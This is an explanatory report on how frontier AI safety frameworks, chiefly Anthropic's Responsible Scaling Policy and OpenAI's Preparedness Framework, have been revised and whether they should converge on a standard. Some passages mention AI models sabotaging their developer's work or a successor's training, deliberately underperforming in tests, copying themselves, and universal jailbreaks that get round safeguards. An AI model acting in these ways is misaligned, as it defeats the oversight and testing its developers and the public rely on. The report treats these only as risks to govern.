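# Should Safety Frameworks for Frontier AI Be Revised Often or Settle Early on a Standard Approach?

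## What safety frameworks contain, and what it means to revise or standardise them

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) explains how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents mostly cover the gravest dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and leave everyday faults like wrong answers to other policies.

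Almost everyone involved expects safety frameworks to change, but they disagree about how much they should. Some argue that frameworks have to keep up with the models, others that a promise is worth little if the developer who made it can rewrite it. People also disagree about whether developers should agree on a common standard now, or whether doing so this early would commit the industry to an untested approach.

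### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a described level of dangerous ability, stated safeguards will be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, discusses at length the example of a model that can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, the developer must make sure that customers cannot easily get that help from the model.

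The "if" half is a capability threshold, in this case the ability to advise a malicious amateur well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing the weapon. The "then" half requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards must hold the model back until it can, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

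Finding out whether a model has reached the threshold is harder than stating what the threshold is. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices with the model and some basic equipment to make the weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Developers can set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty instead, but more often they ask the model written questions about biology and chemistry, which is a much easier test than making the weapon. A model that fails this test is probably not dangerous in this way, but passing doesn't establish that it is. Some developers therefore leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

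Such a commitment appeals partly because people who disagree about the danger can all accept it. Someone who expects the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, and a sceptic can regard the promise as requiring little more than some testing.

### The parts of a framework

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, compares twelve developers' frameworks element by element in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table shows the counts from that edition beside those from the March 2025 edition, which covered the same developers.

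| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Updating over time | 12 | 12 |

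In March, updating was the only element present in all twelve frameworks. Small changes in the table may not reflect changes in the frameworks themselves. For example, METR credited Cohere with safeguards on deployed models in December but not in March, even though Cohere's framework was still its first published version. The change probably came from METR's reading of it.

A developer writing a framework first chooses which risks to cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sees a consensus forming around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour, which includes models that automate AI research. Each member covers at least two of these. The Forum considers frameworks most useful for risks that a model worsens more than existing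 tools such as search engines do, that could cause very large harm, that have a credible path to that harm, and whose effects could be sudden or irreversible. Cohere, which sells to businesses, instead concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

The next component is capability thresholds, which developers word differently even for the same risk. In METR's December survey, Anthropic's threshold for weapons was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI also focused on novices, but measured the help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considered how much expected harm a model would add, compared with a world without generative AI, if used by people with low to medium resources. Most developers describe their thresholds in words, though xAI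 and Magic rely more on scores in quantitative tests.

A developer can measure a model's risk against a fixed baseline in the past, or against a moving baseline, counting only what the model adds to whatever is already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which each model adds a little risk and the total keeps growing, but that a fixed one could handicap a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Its members have not agreed on which to use. When OpenAI (2023) published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, it called its estimates of risk levels and thresholds speculative.

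A framework also has to specify when to test and which versions of a model to test. In that beta version, OpenAI committed to testing before, during and after training, and again whenever effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. It would first test versions adapted for misuse, without safeguards, to see the worst case, and then test again with safeguards in place.

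Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), numbered sets that grow stricter for more capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes an ASL-3 set that includes classifiers that guard against dangerous uses, special access for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls against theft of the model's weights. Someone must then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. At Microsoft that person is an executive officer or a delegate, and at Cohere it is the chief scientist. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked clear decision authority, numerical thresholds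 and truly independent audits.

The last part of a framework is the clause on updating it, which is sometimes very loose. Naver, for example, promises only to keep updating its framework as circumstances change. OpenAI undertakes to review its framework at least once a year, and Microsoft to discuss every six months how its own might need to improve. Microsoft also says, more frankly than most, that it expects advances in the science may add requirements or remove the need for existing ones.

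### Where frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 while consulting with several parties. Anthropic's first policy bears the date 19 September 2023. A week later METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the general case. A good policy, in its account, would cover:

- limits, the observations that would make it unsafe to go on;
- protections, the measures needed to contain the risk;
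- evaluation, the procedures for catching early warning signs;
- response, including readiness to pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check that the developer keeps its commitments.

Under accountability, METR also asked for assurance that changes to the policy would not happen in a "rushed or opaque way". It hoped that developers would adopt policies quickly, outsiders would criticise them, and practice would improve through use, with industry-wide standards, outside audits and regulation coming over time. Anthropic's chief executive had a similar sequence in mind. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) called such policies a prototype for regulation and said that his company's first attempt was almost certainly imperfect. The plan from the start was therefore to revise first and standardise later, but METR set no date for the change, and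 much of the present argument is about when it should happen.

OpenAI followed in December 2023. The largest push came in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also agreed that their approaches might evolve and promised to explain any changes publicly.

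Four more companies joined later, and twelve of the twenty had frameworks when METR counted in December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise put the number at twelve or more, over half of them announced that year. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR did not include in its twelve. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework, as Anthropic explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

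### How often, and how alike

The debate about revising frameworks conflates how often a single developer changes its framework with how similar different developers' frameworks are. Convergence means that developers come to use the same thresholds, tests, safeguards or procedures. A developer can keep revising its framework without moving away from a common standard, and the standard itself can change.

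The leading developers revise their frameworks often, but the frameworks still differ. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In November, the July version was still the latest listed in METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frameworks with similar methods vary in how they define levels of risk, how often developers test, how much buffer they leave and how extensive their safeguards are. For instance, some provide for deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others provide only for pausing development. Revision can also make frameworks differ more. Between METR's two 2025 surveys, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation.

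Frameworks can also differ from each other without changing over time. In March 2025, Cohere and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, covered quite different dangers. Cohere covered those described above, and G42 covered biological threats and cyberattacks. In December, METR recorded the same risk areas for each company as in March. Nine months is a short time, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their risk areas in that period.

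The Seoul commitments are a shared text that nobody has rewritten. The UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists one update after publication, in February 2025, which only added signatories. The text may have lasted partly because it is general. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so the signatories have no reason to revise the shared text when new evidence about a particular capability appears.

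The remaining option is a common standard that changes regularly, as building codes do. The body responsible for a code issues a new edition every few years, and builders in the places that adopt it move to the new rules together. Frontier AI has no real equivalent yet. The closest thing is a rule in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by METR, that requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. Developers who sign therefore share a timetable for review but still have separate frameworks. A new body may be able to write a common one. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

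How often a safety framework changes is a separate question from who controls its text. The objection that a developer can rewrite its own promises is about control, so a common standard set by an outside body would answer it, even if that body revised the standard every year. Similarly, evidence that thresholds need frequent correction does not show that each developer should correct them alone.

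### Four kinds of revision

"Revision" covers very different kinds of change. The developer might clarify the earlier commitment about the novice and the weapon by defining a novice as someone with an undergraduate science degree. It might tighten the commitment by requiring safeguards as soon as a model can help a trained expert, or loosen it by making its promise to hold a model back conditional on competitors doing the same. Or it might restructure the commitment, replacing a fixed list of safeguards with a duty to argue in each case that the risk is low. Restructuring is the hardest to classify as stricter or laxer, because the old and new duties may not correspond.

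Telling these apart takes close reading. In METR's March 2025 survey, Anthropic's weapons threshold referred to help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. By December the wording was "create/obtain and deploy". Taken literally, the change from "or" to "and" means that a model must help with more of the process before the threshold applies, even though the edit looks like tidying. The newer text also clarifies who counts as having a basic technical background.

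Loosening a framework can also be justified. Magic, which develops coding models, reserves the right to raise a threshold if public evidence emerges that models above it can spread without significant catastrophic risk. Dropping a safeguard that proves unnecessary frees effort for something else. But a developer under commercial pressure could give the same justification for loosening its framework.

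One new version can contain several kinds of revision at once. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. This change restructured the policy and loosened part of it. Version 3.0 also introduced new duties, including regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as reinforcing what had worked and adding transparency, but it also acknowledged in the policy itself that its earlier commitment to acceptable absolute levels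 of risk had applied regardless of what competitors did. Both descriptions are accurate, so judging whether a new version is stronger or weaker has to start with the individual clauses.

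## How Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) introduced version 1.0 of its policy as a framework that "will evolve over time". The table sorts the main changes by type, following the changelog at the back of the policy.

| Version | In force from | Days since previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Restructured: an argued case replaces fixed tests. Loosened: longer testing interval. Tightened: new threshold for AI research |
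| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Tightened: new weapons threshold. Clarified: AI research threshold split in two. Loosened: no promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Loosened: more insiders excluded from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Restructured: company plans separated from industry recommendations. Loosened: commitment to hold models back. Tightened: Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
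| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clarified: automated-research threshold, freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Tightened: more oversight of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Mixed: new wording of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Loosened: automated-research threshold, circulation of Risk Reports inside the company. Tightened: disclosure of redactions |

Anthropic made the first four revisions over 889 days and the next four over 134. The later ones are much smaller, so the policy's substance has changed less quickly than the number of revisions suggests. The pace has since slowed again. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest, 147 days after it took effect.

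### Testing rules in version 2.0

Before writing version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four ways it had not followed the text exactly. The policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic had finished the latest round three days late. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with others it thought better. Some tests lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the tests could not establish the sixfold buffer in scale that the policy required between a model and the danger point. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

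In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the policy. It doubled the testing interval to six months, clarified the passage on autonomy tasks, and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates. In the changelog, Anthropic justified the longer interval by saying that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to run tests often when they could have been making them more thorough, which is a better reason than a three-day delay. A model with four times the effective compute of the last one Anthropic fully assessed still needs a new assessment, even if six months have not passed.

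Anthropic also stopped specifying the tests in advance, as version 1.0 had done. Version 2.0 instead asked for an affirmative case, meaning an argument from evidence that a model is far enough below each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

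This rule is stricter in one respect, because the burden of proof falls on whoever says the model is below the threshold. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed to treating the model as over the threshold if the company could not show otherwise. But the rule is also easier to interpret leniently, because Anthropic both writes the affirmative case and decides whether it succeeds. If the developer had instead named a test a year earlier, an outsider could check whether the model passed it.

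Anthropic loosened one threshold and added another. In version 1.0, a model's ability to copy itself and keep operating without human help triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint that triggers more testing, having concluded that the abilities it first described did not call for ASL-3. The new threshold covers models that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic also revised the ASL-3 safeguards to state the results they had to achieve, and removed much of the detail about how to achieve them.

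The changelog covers only the changes Anthropic considered most notable, and it omits one loosening of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic widened an escape clause. Version 1.0 let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Version 2.0 extended the clause to cases where any developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

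### Two revisions before ASL-3

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic revised the policy twice in the weeks before it first used ASL-3.

Version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into numbered groups, so the promise added unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved up to stricter safeguards. This is a weaker promise, because a developer can reconsider a list without producing any new tests.

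Version 2.1 also described what more dangerous models might do. One new threshold covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. Anthropic expected models that crossed it to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to describe in a future update. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never clearly defined these safeguards.

Version 2.2 changed a footnote about the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights. Previously, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the standard's scope were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

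Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not warrant protection against either group. For weapons, it worried mainly that many people would gain access to an unguarded model. It considered theft less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, and it noted that few employees could steal the weights. For automated research, it worried that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

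This reasoning is plausible, but the timing raises suspicion. When version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, all of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2, and the company activated ASL-3 later that month. When a developer narrows a standard just before having to meet it, readers of the changelog cannot tell whether it found a mistake in the standard or found that it could not comply.

### What version 3.0 changed

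Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite. Its central table lists the company's own plans for each capability threshold beside its recommendations for the industry.

The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations to the industry widens as the danger grows. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which it expects to satisfy its recommendation. For a model that could help expert teams make new and far worse weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. But it recommends much more demanding safeguards, which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. This probably means Security Level 4 on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. Williams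 and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by states.

The difference is greatest for models that could automate AI research. The company's plan there is largely a list of work to do:

- ambitious research projects on security;
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats and suspicious behaviour;
- systematic tests of how Claude, Anthropic's model, behaves;
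- internal attempts to break the safeguards that find more weaknesses than paid outsiders do.

Anthropic recommends that AI companies present a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the user is backed by a leading state or is a malicious employee with full access. It says a company's safeguards should be able to restrain employees, including the chief executive.

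The rewrite also dropped the numbered levels for future models. ASL-2 and ASL-3 had been fairly detailed, but Anthropic had left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. Anthropic still uses ASL as a name for safeguards already in place. For more capable models, it now specifies what a developer should be able to argue instead of listing controls, an approach it found "overly rigid". Anthropic acknowledged that developers might have very different ideas of a good argument, and thought that outside bodies would eventually have to judge the arguments.

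Anthropic also changed the list of risks. It added sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on heavily, such as a model that tampers with the training of its successor. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals in the policy.

Two new kinds of document accompany the policy. One is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, which describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It covers public models and some that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic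 must get outside review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of nonbinding goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy work. Anthropic commits to report whether it meets them, and to try not to lower a goal merely because it expects to miss it.

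### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic wrote version 1.0, it hoped the policy would force it to build safeguards in time and encourage competitors to adopt similar rules. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that both hopes had largely come true. It developed better classifiers for blocking dangerous content because it had to comply with ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

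Anthropic had also hoped that capability thresholds would create agreement about danger. Once a model crossed one, the company would show its evidence to governments and competitors and urge them to act. This mostly did not happen because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

It calls this problem the "zone of ambiguity", and its main example is biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick, easy tests the company can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case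 for asking others to do the same.

Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and that the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. RAND had described its Security Level 5, which aims to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but rejected the idea because it would defeat the purpose of the policy.

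The burden of meeting the higher safety levels explains more of the loosening than ambiguity about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the previous version, Anthropic already had to treat a model as though it had crossed the threshold in uncertain cases. It took that precaution with ASL-3 and found the burden reasonable. At the next level, the same precaution could have required safeguards that the company believed it could not build alone, which would have forced it to stop.

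Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it loosened its commitment before it had faced that choice with any model. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has also argued more broadly against rigid commitments.

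### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund write that they reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive on closer study. Their main concern is the loss of the commitment to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. A pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal of danger. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is too high and justifies releasing the model anyway, the report is unlikely to have the same effect.

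They still give this loss less weight, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and because the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. They recognise that this defence has a drawback, since many people had taken the commitment as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the complaint more strongly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

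Williams and Freund think that when Anthropic reached a level whose safeguards it could not provide, its best choice was to drop the commitment and explain why. The alternatives they consider are pausing, which would have meant falling behind, and using the escape clause, which would have given Anthropic an incentive to understate how much risk its models added. They also report a worry that the old policy discouraged honesty about capabilities, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards.

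This comparison is persuasive only if Anthropic had no other options. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have committed to more without competitors' cooperation, for instance to minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or to board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

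Williams and Freund see real gains in the new documents. No other frontier developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed, and the reports cover internal models, which can be dangerous before release. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost was comparable. But it still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Williams and Freund conclude that the value of the change depends on how Anthropic implements it and how competitors respond.

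### The new documents in use

Anthropic released its first Risk Report in February 2026, and an outside reviewer, METR (2026), examined the section on automated research. METR published two versions of its review, the second allowing for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even with those changes, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the models, and METR thought the small sample and the framing of the questions made the results weak evidence about risk.

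The second report, published on 14 August, revealed more. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it disclosed that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months. It also downgraded the safety verdict that Anthropic had given itself in February. This admission is some evidence that the reports can reveal information that damages Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the changes to the policy since the previous report.

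Anthropic has changed the rules for these reports several times. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction at a high level, which it was already doing. It also required the company to share the unredacted report with at least 200 staff, rather than everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Employees are among the few people able to notice a misleading redaction, so having fewer of them read the full report weakens the check on redactions.

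The Roadmap's record is short but fairly good. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed a third goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that at least matched everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic compared an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. It had described its confidence in reaching this goal as moderate, so it had not just chosen one it was sure to meet, but it also judged the result itself.

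### Moving thresholds

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel weapons so that it requires more capability from the model but less potential damage from the weapon. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now a model must be able to stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could complete a project for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon only has to threaten consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

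Anthropic has rewritten the threshold for automated research more often than any other threshold. Version 2.0 introduced it, and version 2.1 split it in two. A model reached the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and the commitment to make an affirmative case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on sabotage risk for its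 most capable models, which partly overlap with such a case.

Version 3.0 kept only a form of the higher threshold, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to either AI progress or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified AI progress and explained the arithmetic. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily achieve this.

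The same revision created two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, if the speedup is plausibly due to automation and could lead to further acceleration. On its website Anthropic described the update as minor, with no significant change to the substance, but in the changelog it conceded that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes".

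Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to cross by the second route. Progress must now also be twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and further acceleration must seem likely, not just possible. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its historical pace without AI, and that AI tools restored it to the old pace. Under version 3.1, this could have counted as crossing the threshold, because progress is double the rate expected without AI. Under version 3.4 it does not, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not indicate. The change reasonably clarifies the threshold's purpose, but it also loosens the policy, because a model can now speed up research considerably before the threshold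 applies.

The exact wording soon mattered. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date of the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the Risk Report, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

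Outsiders cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

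On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which models, how much acceleration or when. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had said it believed, with some uncertainty, that this model had not crossed the threshold by itself. The rule requiring outside review refers to models that cross the threshold, so it is unclear whether a determination about expected progress triggers it.

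Meeting the threshold would have had heavier consequences under version 2.2. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, that version required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which is strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights. Anthropic could have argued that a forecast about future models did not yet trigger this requirement, or it could have used the escape clause. Version 3.4 recommends that level of security to the industry, but obliges Anthropic itself only to carry out the security projects, logging, testing and reports in its company plan. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

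## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers have revised theirs

OpenAI published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, while Anthropic went through nine versions of its policy. OpenAI's beta version is dated 18 December 2023, and version 2, a thorough rewrite, followed almost 16 months later, on 15 April 2025. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI changed much of how it trains and tests its models, but it put the new rules in other documents and did not revise the framework. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework every seven to nine months between May 2024 and April 2026.

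### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI built the beta version around a scorecard that rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was rated medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

Version 2 separates two judgements that the rating had combined. OpenAI first decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and then whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The table compares the beta with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

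| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| What OpenAI rates | Risk, before and after safeguards | Capability, then the adequacy of safeguards |
| Main categories | Cybersecurity; CBRN weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is medium or lower | High models have sufficient safeguards |
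| Condition for further development | Risk after safeguards is high or lower | Critical models have sufficient safeguards |
| Less understood risks | A search for unknown risks | Five research categories |

OpenAI explained in the change log that it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in running the framework. This is plausible, since neither level stopped a release. But outsiders could also use the lower levels to judge roughly how fast a danger was approaching, because a move from low to medium was a public warning. OpenAI still promises to publish test results for each category it tracks, so readers who understand the tests can follow the trend, though with more work.

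The two remaining levels, High and Critical, have general definitions. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model creates a new route to such harm, one without precedent. In biology, for example, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help.

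Version 2 also gives five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. The risk must be:

- plausible, with an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, so that tests can closely follow the potential for harm;
- severe;
- net new, meaning that existing tools, such as those available in 2021, could not produce the same outcome;
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

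Using these criteria, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons into the new research categories. It also split up model autonomy. A model's ability to accelerate AI research became a tracked category, while its abilities to carry out long tasks without direction and to copy itself and survive became research categories.

Under the measurability criterion, a danger can lose its place on the main list because it is hard to study, even if it is large. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons off the list partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It moved self-copying off because its account of how the harm would happen was not yet mature.

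The research categories partly make up for this. For each one, OpenAI promises to develop better tests and a clearer account of the harm, and it lists possible responses. For instance, if a model might be deliberately underperforming in a test, testers could assume a cautious upper estimate of its real ability. But these categories have no thresholds of their own, so a model's score in one of them cannot by itself hold up a release.

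OpenAI also changed when it tests its models. In the beta, it promised to test again whenever effective compute more than doubled, but by 2025 reasoning methods were producing better models with less extra training. Version 2 ties testing to deployment instead. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, major changes to existing models, and AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. Automated tests run on every covered model, and experts conduct slower studies to check whether the automated results are reliable. OpenAI would test a model during development only if its forecasts suggested a severe risk at that stage.

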